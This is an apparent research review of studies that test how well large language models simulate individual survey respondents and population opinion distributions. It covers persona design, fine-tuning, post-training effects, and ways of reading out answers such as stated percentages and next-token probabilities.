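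In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar gap with different people and models. They built personas for 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries, describing each person's country, circumstances and personal values. The models then used these personas to answer 15 attitude questions. Predictions from a regression trained on human answers correlated at 0.44 with the real answers, compared with 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

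### Fine-tuning widened the spread and lost the signal

The models' predictions also varied too little. Their typical spread was 63% of the human spread in the new studies, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. GPT-3's predictions for the election studies varied about as much as human answers, but that comparison covers only four items.

The model's distributions also had the wrong shape. Ahn and colleagues squeezed the human answers to each item until they had the same average and spread as the model's. In the new studies, the skew of the original human distributions correlated at 0.75 with the skew of the squeezed ones, but at only 0.40 with the skew of the model's. Stretching the model's answers would therefore not have made them match the human ones.

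Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, might seem a natural remedy. The Twin-2K-500 team had tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' records, and Peng and colleagues had tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' earlier answers. Peng and colleagues' training examples did not include the answers from the new studies, on which their model was tested. The Twin-2K-500 team did not say which participants it had used for training. Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions:

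| | GPT-4.1, new studies | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to human answers | 63% → 93% | 58% → 72% |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points | 4.3 → 1.7 | 5.7 → 0.5 |
| Correlation with human averages across items | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |

After training, GPT-4.1's answers were almost as varied as human ones, so a researcher who checked only the spread would have chosen the trained model. But its answers contained less than half as much information about people's particular views, and its averages missed the human averages by 20.3 points, up from 8.6.

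The training examples may have taught the models how varied people's answers are without teaching them which people give which answers. Better training might still help, since these were only two attempts, one of them on a small set of people, and Peng and colleagues noted that their tuned model had become worse at following instructions.

SocSci210 shows how training can appear to work. Ahn and colleagues compared two versions of Socrates with GPT-4o-mini, which had received no training on these studies:

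| Model | De-meaned R², studies used in training | De-meaned R², other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to reproduce answers | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Socrates, trained to prefer real answers to alternatives | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Socrates seems much better than the untuned model at distinguishing individuals on the studies used in training, but neither version of Socrates has a meaningful advantage on new studies. Most of what Socrates learned was apparently specific to the questions it had already seen, which don't need to be simulated because people have already answered them.

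### Asking a simulated person twice

Models also differ from people when asked the same question again. Suchecki and Florès start from Zaller and Feldman's view that a respondent's answer varies somewhat with what comes to mind. If a model worked this way, repeating a prompt should produce much of the variation found among people who share a profile. In their tests, the variation across repeated runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona did not explain.

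The simulated answers instead stayed closer to the typical answer for the profile than real people's answers did. Suchecki and Florès estimated that typical answer from the human data. It correlated at 0.59 with Gemini's answers, 0.55 with GPT-5-mini's and 0.44 with real people's.

Adding randomness can make the answers more varied, but it makes each simulated person less consistent. Bang and colleagues tested this on a survey in which people answered the same 14 policy questions twice, ten days apart. They tried several common ways to make simulated answers less uniform, including higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to be less stereotypical. With the language model Qwen, the simulated people had only 33% to 59% of the human test-retest reliability. A researcher who used them to simulate two waves of a survey would see about twice as much opinion change as really occurred.

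## Experiments that change what the model is told about a person

A model can mispredict someone's answer because the persona lacks the facts that would reveal it, because the model gives those facts the wrong weight, or because it answers with a stereotype of the person's group. Experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time can help tell these explanations apart. An ordinary regression that uses the same facts should do as badly as the model if the persona lacks the information, but better if the model weights the facts wrongly. If the model relies on stereotypes, its answers should change too much when the group label changes, and its answers for people who share a label should be too similar. All three explanations can be true at once, so the experiments are mostly useful for estimating how much each one contributes.

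### The country name does most of the work

The most thorough experiment of this kind is Wang's study of the European Social Survey. It covers 42 items, from trust in the police to life satisfaction, and 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. The full persona lists 20 facts about a respondent, including country, age, education, income and position on the left–right scale. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, answered every item for every persona. Wang then added and removed facts and reran the simulation, which produced about 35 million attempted answers in total.

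Wang measured the population match for each item by correlating the simulated country averages with the real ones. The table gives Qwen's median correlation across the 42 items.

| What the persona contains | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender and age | −0.03 |
| Country name only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age and country name | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| All facts except country and region | 0.34 |

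Giving the model only the country name worked as well as any of these personas, and better than the full profile. Adding education, main activity and income lowered the correlation, and income accounted for nearly all of the drop.

The profile without a country name still reached 0.34, probably because the other facts contain clues to the country. A simple classifier using details such as the wording of education levels identified the country from such a profile 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

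Wang also gave every persona the wrong country. On the 29 items whose scales ran in the expected direction, the answers' correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The wrong name made the answers less like those of the real country, but they matched the wrongly named country hardly any better than the real one, apparently because of the rest of the profile.

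The same answers contained almost no information about individuals. The median correlation across people within a country was at most 0.028, or less than 0.1% of the variance, for every model Wang used and for both first- and third-person prompts. The regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Even in Israel, the best-predicted country, the average correlation was only 0.077. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation in Qwen's answers within countries was random rather than tied to the persona, so the answers were in effect an estimated average for each country plus noise.

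Wang compared those guesses with a method that uses no language model and predicts each country's average from the real averages of its neighbours. This method ranked countries about as well as the guesses based on the country name alone (0.55 compared with 0.52). But its typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen with the full profile. On a 0–10 scale, that is about half a point instead of nearly two. The neighbour method was closer on 41 of the 42 items.

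Unlike the model, this method needs real survey data from nearby countries, but anyone who can validate a silicon sample across Europe already has such data. The two models tested are small and fairly old, so a stronger one might do better.

### Scales that run backwards

On 11 of the 42 items, Qwen tended to rank the countries in reverse. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11 items, a higher number means less of what the question asks about. On the item about gay men and lesbians, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. A model that associates a country with tolerance might well answer 5, which indicates intolerance on this scale.

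Wang tested this by naming the two ends of the scale in words for 22 of the items and changing nothing else. Qwen's median correlation across countries rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Adding the country name had made the rankings worse on the reversed items, but once the ends were named, adding it improved the rankings on 8 of the 10 reversed items in the main comparison. Llama's rankings improved similarly. The correlation across people within countries rose only from 0.010 to 0.079.

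Explaining the scale in a few words doubled the population match, but individual predictions remained far worse than a simple regression's. Two studies of the same model and items could therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one included this explanation.

An earlier version of Wang's personas shows the same problem in individual answers. It mistakenly included seven facts that the survey items also covered. One was how many people the respondent could discuss personal matters with. Qwen mostly copied this number, and the correlation was 0.85. It fell to 0.04 once Wang removed the fact. The personas also stated how healthy each person was, but the correlation for the health item, where 1 means very good health, was −0.33. The answer was in the prompt, but Qwen probably turned it into the wrong number, and more information about the person would not fix that.

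### Why a well-matched country can have badly predicted people

Wang ranked the 30 countries by how well the model matched their averages and by how well it predicted individuals, and found no positive relationship between the two rankings. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.21, which is not clearly different from zero. Of the 435 possible pairs of countries, 232 came out in opposite orders, about as many as chance would produce. For example, the simulated averages tracked the real ones more closely for Switzerland than for Israel (0.91 compared with 0.75), but the predictions for individuals were worse for Switzerland (0.014 compared with 0.077).

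Matching a country's averages requires different knowledge from predicting individual answers. Suppose trust in the police averages 7 out of 10 in some country and trust in politicians averages 4. A model that gives every persona a 7 for the police and a 4 for politicians matches both averages without distinguishing between individuals. To predict individual answers, the model would have to capture how income or ideology relates to trust within that country. Because all the individual correlations were close to zero, much of the ranking based on them may be noise.

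### How much the persona leaves out

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well the facts usually included in personas predict people's answers. In ten datasets where several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity or politeness, regressions on facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. For comparison, a regression on the characteristics and political attitudes of American voters explained 72% of the variance in their 2012 presidential vote.

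Hu and Collier had language models answer 21 questions for 600 respondents to the 2012 American National Election Studies. The models explained more of the variance on questions where a regression also explained more. Tulu 2, one of the best models they tested, explained about 81% as much variance as the regression did. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained almost none. Wang's regression explained only about 4%, so we would expect near-zero correlations there, given Hu and Collier's results. Language models seem able to use strong clues, such as a person's party in a question about voting, but tend to miss weak ones.

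In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether teaching a model how demographics relate to opinions improves its predictions of individuals. They trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave to texts. One version of the model was given only the text. Other versions were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number. The ID number contains no information about the rater, but the model can use it to learn that person's habits from their other ratings.

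For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographic facts improved the predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. Neither made a meaningful difference for new raters. The improvement from demographic facts came mainly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so those facts identified them just as an ID number would. Predictions didn't improve consistently for people with common combinations. The model had apparently learned to recognize individual raters but learned very little about how demographic groups differ.

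This is good evidence that the information is missing, because the model could have learned the right weights in training. Hu and Collier's regressions support the same conclusion, since facts about the raters explained only 1.4% to 3.6% of the variance on three of the same sources of ratings. A larger training set might still reveal more patterns, but only weak ones.

### Facts with the wrong weight

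Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because regressions often predict answers better than language models do from the same persona. The personas that Suchecki and Florès used contained 31 facts, 21 of them statements about personal values. A regression on these facts explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 7% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The regression left about four fifths of the variance unexplained, partly because people answer inconsistently, but the language models explained less than half as much as the regression did.

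Suchecki and Florès traced part of this loss to what they call over-determination: the persona determines the simulated answers far more strongly than it determines real ones. They split the variation in answers into the part that the 31 facts predict and the remainder. The table gives both as proportions of the total variance in human answers.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
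| Predicted by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remainder | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The small remainder is expected, because a simulator that always made its best guess would have none. But the best possible guesses from these personas would vary by only about 0.19, as much as the predictable part of people's answers. Gemini's figure is 3.2 times as large, which makes the differences between its personas roughly 1.8 times too wide. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied more between personas than real people's answers varied in total. A researcher who looked only at the total spread would find Gemini's answers fairly realistic and miss that too much of the spread came from differences between personas.

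The models also relied on different facts from those that best predict people's answers. Country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers, but only 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Values accounted for 37% in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave particular weight to values that resembled the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, country was the strongest predictor of people's answers, and a respondent's belief in equal treatment accounted for 14% of the predictable variation. That belief accounted for 48% in Gemini's answers and 67% in GPT-5-mini's.

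The country name mattered most in Wang's experiment, but this doesn't necessarily show the opposite. Wang's personas contained no values, so the models had fewer facts that resembled the questions. Wang's main result also concerned differences between countries, which the country name is bound to affect more than it affects differences between people.

Suchecki and Florès then hid the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini on each question, which removed about half of the variation tied to the persona. When they estimated the effect of hiding only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The model seems to rely heavily on whichever available fact best fits the question. The prompt always listed the values right before the question, which may have increased their influence.

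On other questions, the persona has too little influence. About 20% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but almost none of the simulated respondents did. Gemini answered "quite interested" 80% of the time and GPT-5-mini did so 89% of the time, but only a third of people chose that answer.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found a similar rigidity in a small test with 100 people and 16 World Values Survey questions. Before answering for a person, the model wrote several claims about the question for each of the person's demographic traits, from the perspective of someone with that trait. On half of the questions, the claims took the same side whatever the demographics. For example, they always supported the government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public places.

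Yu and colleagues hoped that having models consider more viewpoints would make the simulations more accurate. The answers became more varied, but for GPT-4o-mini the share of exact matches on questions about gender fell from 40% to 30%. The researchers attribute this to the training that makes chatbots agreeable to human raters, though they did not compare models with and without it.

Models can therefore misuse the persona by relying on it too little or too much. Qwen's answers within each country were almost entirely random, while the persona predicted 73% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Neither model predicted individuals well. The two studies also used different personas and ways of presenting the scale, so model size may not explain the contrast.

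### Stereotypes of parties and other groups

A model can give a fact about a person the wrong weight by relying on a stereotype, answering with what people commonly say about a group instead of what its members say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argued in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that language models are likely to misportray groups, by giving them views that differ from their members' own, and to flatten them, by making their members too similar. Tests of four models against 3,200 participants with 16 demographic identities found both problems.

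One likely reason is that internet text seldom states its author's race, age or income (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*). A model can therefore learn how people write about a group more easily than how the group's members write.

Shor and colleagues' paper is an unfinished draft, but its main table covers about 30 models, an unusually wide range. The models predicted how more than 17,000 Americans had answered 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of the answers. Predicting the majority answer for everyone would have matched about 57%, so the personas contained useful information.

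Much of that information was party affiliation. Shor and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real and simulated answers and concluded that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and used other facts much less accurately. They also placed real and simulated respondents on a single left–right scale based on all their answers. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider than the real one for 26 of the 27 models compared, and for most it was more than twice the real gap. These personas used the respondents' actual party, so the result fits the earlier explanation that Verasight's simulated partisans looked too moderate because Verasight had predicted party and past vote separately.

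A model can exaggerate party differences and still estimate the national total fairly accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy were off by 10 points on average for the whole sample, but by 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The average error within these groups, weighted by group size, was about 21 points. The error for the whole sample was about half as large only because errors in different groups partly cancelled out.

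People who don't fit the usual image of their party should be the hardest for such a model to predict. Shor and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but their detailed figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are mixed. The average error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly smaller than for Republicans as a whole. However, the model correctly identified the majority position among Black Republicans on only half of the 30 policies, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The sample included only 121 Black Republicans, so their true majority position is uncertain on closely divided questions.

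The stereotype explanation fits the effect of party well, and it could also explain why the country name had such a large effect in Wang's experiment. But Wang's results can't show whether Qwen had learned what surveys found in each country or only what people say about that country, because both would produce a plausible ranking. The explanation fits Suchecki and Florès's results less well. When a model concludes that someone who cares about nature must feel responsible for climate change, it is overusing a fact about that person rather than repeating a belief about a demographic group.

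### Does the order of the facts matter?

If a model weighted each fact by its real importance, the order of the facts in the prompt should not matter. Shor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate 200 respondents 100 times, shuffling the order of the demographic and ideological facts but keeping their wording the same. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. For each of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest estimates differed by 6 to 20 percentage points.

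These ranges probably overstate the effect of order. They compare the two most extreme of 100 runs, while the standard deviation across runs was only 1 to 4 points. If every simulated person answered yes or no at random, a total based on 200 people would have a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points even if the order never changed. Separating the effect of order from this randomness would require repeating the same order many times and measuring how much less the totals varied.

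Hu and Collier also changed the order and wording of the persona facts and found that their models performed about equally well. This is compatible with Shor and colleagues' result because Hu and Collier measured how well the models predicted individuals. Suppose a new order switches 5 of 100 simulated people from no to yes, and 3 of the 5 really would have said yes. The share answering yes rises by five points, but the number of correct predictions rises by only one. Researchers who report such shares should therefore average over several orders, even if individual accuracy seems stable.

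### What interviews and attitude records add

Defenders of digital twins can reply that most of these experiments used thin personas, and that a model can't be expected to know someone from their age and country. Richer records do help, but the gain varies. In Park and colleagues' study, exact matches rose from 60% with demographic facts to 69% with interviews. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation across people rose only from 0.15 with demographic facts to 0.20 with full records.

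These results probably differ largely because of how closely the record relates to the question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured how much information each of 76 to 200 facts about survey respondents gives about their party preference, view of immigration or religious stance. The most informative fifth of the facts contained about half of the information. Choosing half of the facts at random captured 44% to 47% of the information, while choosing half in a way that favoured the informative ones captured 79% to 86%. For most models, accuracy on party preference and immigration followed the amount of information more closely than the number of facts.

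As the researchers added facts at random, the gains usually shrank. When GPT-4.1 predicted party preference, the first fifth of the facts raised accuracy by 27% compared with no facts. The second fifth raised it by another 12% and the third by 9%. The fourth lowered it by 1%, and the last raised it by 4%.

More facts can also improve individual predictions while worsening the population match. When Wang and colleagues doubled the share of facts given to a large Qwen model from 12.5% to 25%, its accuracy on immigration rose by 9%, but the distance between the simulated and real distributions grew by 11%. The share of people the model predicted would call the impact of immigration "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, while the real share was 31%. Individual accuracy and the population match moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps the researchers examined.

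## Experiments that change training or the way answers are read out

Besides improving the persona, researchers can retrain the model or change how they read out its answers. Either change can bring the answers much closer to the population's opinion distribution, often with little effect on predictions for individuals.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The result is a base model. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose that after a certain passage 60% of writers continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

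$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

If the true probability of an answer is 0.6 and the model assigns it probability $q$, the expected log loss is 0.67 when $q$ is 0.6, 0.98 when it is 0.9, and 1.85 when it is 0.99. The loss is lowest when $q$ matches the true probability, so pretraining favors calibrated probabilities over what someone might write in a given context. That is close to what a silicon sample needs, although the people who write about a topic such as public transport aren't a random sample of the public.

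The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant by rewarding it for replies that people (or other models) prefer. If raters prefer "yes" 60% of the time, a model that answers "yes" with probability $q$ earns an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the base model, which keeps the model from always giving the preferred reply, but its answers still tend to concentrate on that reply. In the transport example, this kind of post-training would reward the majority rule, whereas pretraining would reward the faithful draw.

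### Simulating people and stating percentages

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of post-training by comparing three base models with their post-trained versions. The study used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey and asked about Americans in general and about six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

Each model did two tasks. In the first, emulation, it answered each question 100 times in its own words as a survey participant, and another language model matched the replies to the survey's answer options. In the second, estimation, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

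| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271. The post-trained models scored much worse when they simulated people, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to make the answers more varied. Measured by shared word pairs, these models' replies to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies.

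The base models also scored poorly, barely beating equal shares on this measure. They did better on Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, scoring 0.42 to 0.46 scale steps compared with 0.58 for equal shares.

Post-training generally made the percentages that models stated more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger post-trained model, had the lowest error, at 0.142. The smallest Olmo model was a partial exception. Post-training reduced its error for the whole country (from 0.235 to 0.175) but increased it for very conservative people (from 0.268 to 0.370).

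When they simulated people, the base models also understated the differences between groups, at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to about twice their real size. This exaggeration resembles the doubled gap between Democrats and Republicans that Shor and colleagues found.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model is always playing an assistant, so when it simulates a Democrat, it gives an assistant's impression of one. Post-training may instead make all output less varied, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Base models can only continue a text, so they completed an interview transcript, while the post-trained models followed instructions. But the gap is large and appears in all three pairs.

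Developers of the strongest models don't release the base versions, so nobody outside those companies can check whether those models show the same trade-off. The trade-off may explain why GPT-3, which had no such post-training when Argyle and colleagues used it, gave answers that varied about as much as people's.

### When a model's stated percentages and its answers disagree

Meister and colleagues used a coin-flip test to show that a model can state a distribution correctly and still assign the wrong probabilities to its next word. They found the same gap on questions about politics, values and books. The table gives GPT-4's average total variation distance from the answers of the groups it was simulating.

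| How GPT-4 gave its answer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Percentages written out | 0.229 |
| A string of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Probabilities of the next token | 0.550 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

Some of the gap between the first two rows is sampling noise, since even a sample of 30 real answers would miss the full distribution by 0.115 on average. Sampling noise can't explain the third row, because the next-token probabilities involve no sampling. A researcher who used only those probabilities would conclude that GPT-4 predicted the distribution less accurately than a guess of equal shares for each answer.

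In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models simulate typical respondents from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They compared the option with the highest stated percentage to the option the model was most likely to give when it had to answer. The two differed on 37% of the questions.

Neither the stated percentages nor the next-token probabilities were clearly better at identifying the most popular human answer. The stated percentages came closer to the human distribution mainly because they were more spread out. Liu and colleagues measured spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when they are evenly split among the options. The human answers scored 0.77 on average, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the next-token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

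Stated percentages can score well just by being spread almost evenly across the answer options. When the prompt named no country, one Olmo model's percentages matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be nearly evenly divided.

Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with a weight chosen to preserve the model's most likely answer. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised agreement with that answer from 72% to 96% but increased the distance from the human distribution from 0.288 to 0.338. That trade-off may be reasonable for studying how a model behaves, but the stated percentages are better for estimating what people think.

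For researchers who also need individual answers, Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the percentages and using a separate program to draw answers from them. This is the group draw from the transport example. It matches the distribution without linking any simulated resident to a real one, so a model can reproduce a poll's result without representing any of its respondents.

People can also estimate how groups answer. Meister and colleagues paid annotators to guess how groups such as Republicans or women had answered the questions. The annotators' guesses were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same questions. An annotator's guess about Republicans as a group doesn't show how a particular Republican answered.

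### Training on group shares

If a model's percentages are off, an obvious remedy is to train it on real ones. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected the answers of 22 American groups to more than 3,000 Pew questions. They fine-tuned four open base models to minimise the difference between predicted and observed shares:

$$L = \sum_{g,\,i} \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

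Here $p_k$ is the share of group $g$ that chose option $k$ on item $i$, and $q_k$ is the model's probability for that option. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. In group A of the transport example, 80% say yes. If the model predicts 60%, the loss is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$$

If 80% of respondents said yes, the loss is 0 when the model predicts 80% and infinite when it predicts 100%, because the model then gives zero probability to an answer that some people gave. The loss therefore trains the model to match the spread of answers rather than always predict the majority answer.

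But the loss formula uses only the share of each group that gave each answer. Suppose group A has five members, and only Ana says no. The observed shares are 80% yes and 20% no. If only Ed had said no instead, the shares would be the same, and so would the loss and every adjustment to the model. Shuffling the answers within each group before training would therefore produce exactly the same model.

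Training brought the models' predicted answer distributions closer to the real ones. On Pew survey questions outside the training data, the Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Predicting equal shares for every answer option would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would score about 0.031. Suh and colleagues report reductions of 32% to 46% across the four models. The models also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and on groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65.

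They then checked whether a model had learned about groups or only about Americans in general. Among real people, answers differ more between distant education levels than between neighbouring ones. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels after training on only two of them, while the original model did not. This is consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic facts hardly helped a trained model predict new individuals, because a model can learn that graduates favour a policy by 55% to 45% and still be poor at predicting a particular graduate's answer.

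More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce the error of one of their smaller models from 0.096 to about 0.07.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss to predict national answer shares in the World Values Survey. They also tested each model with randomly chosen countries in place of the right ones. The table shows results for the post-trained Llama 3 8B on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

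| | Right country | Random country |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.786 |

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, nearly nine tenths of the improvement from training also appeared with a random country name, so the model had mostly learned how people in any country tend to answer such questions. The country name did matter more after training, as Cao and colleagues emphasise, but the model's predictions still varied less between countries than the real answers did.

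The fine-tuned model scored about 0.88 for new countries on questions it had trained on, but about 0.78 on new questions, which are the ones most worth simulating.

Before fine-tuning, the base version of Llama 3 did much better than the post-trained version (0.765 compared with 0.613). Afterwards, the post-trained version was slightly ahead (0.823 compared with 0.812). Fine-tuning on a modest amount of survey data can therefore undo the damage post-training does to a model's answer probabilities at the level of national shares.

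### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, left the models unchanged and corrected their output with a regression that predicts the human share for an answer option from the model's share. Across 15 models and three surveys, this improved the match by 16.3% on average, and as few as five known human distributions were enough to fit a useful correction. Adding a demographic description to the prompt did not consistently improve the match.

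The correction also nearly erased the differences between ways of reading out answers. When the prompt named no group, the five main models averaged 64 out of 100 with five sampled answers and 80 with stated percentages. After the correction, both methods scored about 85.

This result may partly reflect how little the regression used the models' output. On the World Values Survey, Kambhatla and colleagues combined those five models with three ways of reading out answers. Nine of the 15 combinations started with scores between 46.5 and 75.3, and all nine ended at exactly 80.3. This could happen if the regression put little or no weight on the model's output and predicted almost the same shares every time. Even where the correction does use the model's output, it adjusts only shares, so, like the training loss, it can't improve the match between answers and people.

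### Training on individual records

Training on one person's answer at a time seems like the natural way to preserve which person gave which answer. Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) is an early example of combining language models with survey records to predict opinions. The usual loss is the pretraining loss, applied to the answer the person chose.

Whether this teaches the model anything about individuals depends on the persona. Suppose the persona contains only the group. For group A, the average loss per person is

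$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the model's probability of a yes. This equals the group loss plus a constant of 0.50, which the model can't change. Training on a million individual records would therefore push the model towards exactly the same answer as training on the group's shares. Individual records add something only if the personas distinguish members of the same group.

The two kinds of training therefore differ only in degree. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains on the shares for each combination of background facts. With enough facts, a combination may describe only one person, and its shares are then that person's answer. Dahiya's approach falls between the two, training a separate add-on to the model for each of about 400 clusters of people who write in similar ways.

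*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of training on individual records from SocSci210, the dataset behind the Socrates models. Supervised fine-tuning used the loss above. Preference training gave the model each person's own answer and one from someone else in the same experiment, and rewarded it for favouring the person's own. Swapping those answers would change this training unless the two people had the same persona. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 14B on the 40 studies left out of training.

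| | Accuracy | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Preference training | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Equal shares for every option | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the distribution of the model's answers much closer to the population's but made its individual predictions less accurate, as expected if the model had moved from giving its best guess for each person towards sampling answers in proportion to their probability. Kolluri and colleagues give much the same explanation. The personas contained only demographic facts, so even with 2.9 million individual answers to learn from, the model learned mostly about distributions.

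Preference training produced the best accuracy, but it was only 1.1 points above the original model's. When Ahn and colleagues re-scored predictions for the held-out studies, they found almost no additional information about individuals.

Training helped more when the model had seen part of the same study. For Llama 3 8B, training on three quarters of a study's experimental conditions cut the distance for the remaining conditions by up to 71%. Preference training on 10% of the participants raised accuracy for other participants in the same studies from 71% to 75%. A researcher who has run a small pilot may therefore benefit more from training than one with a new question.

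### One pilot survey scored in three ways

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods using the same small pilot. The data came from a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The pilot contained 74 of the respondents, and the other 1,392 formed the test set. The personas included demographics, thinking style, sources of COVID-19 news and emotional reactions to the pandemic.

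The researchers measured each person's discernment, or how well they tell true claims from false ones, by subtracting their average rating of the false claims from their average rating of the true ones. They scored each method in three ways: how far the distribution of simulated discernment was from the real one (marginal fidelity), how well the simulation reproduced the relations between discernment and 12 personal characteristics (structural fidelity), and how strongly simulated and real discernment correlated across people (individual fidelity).

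| Method | Marginal (0 is best) | Structural (1 is best) | Individual (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all 36 claims | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| All claims, plus five pilot respondents as examples | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, plus five examples | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning, answers as text | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
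| Fine-tuning, answers from a classifier | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

When the model rated all the claims at once, adding examples of other respondents brought the distribution much closer to the human one but improved individual predictions only slightly. Asking about one claim at a time improved the individual correlation far more and required no human answers.

The last two rows come from the same model, Qwen3 8B, trained on data from the same 74 people. One version wrote its answer as text. In the other, a small added classifier used the model's internal state to choose among the options. The classifier version did much better on all three scores, which again shows how much the results depend on how researchers read out an answer. However, Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

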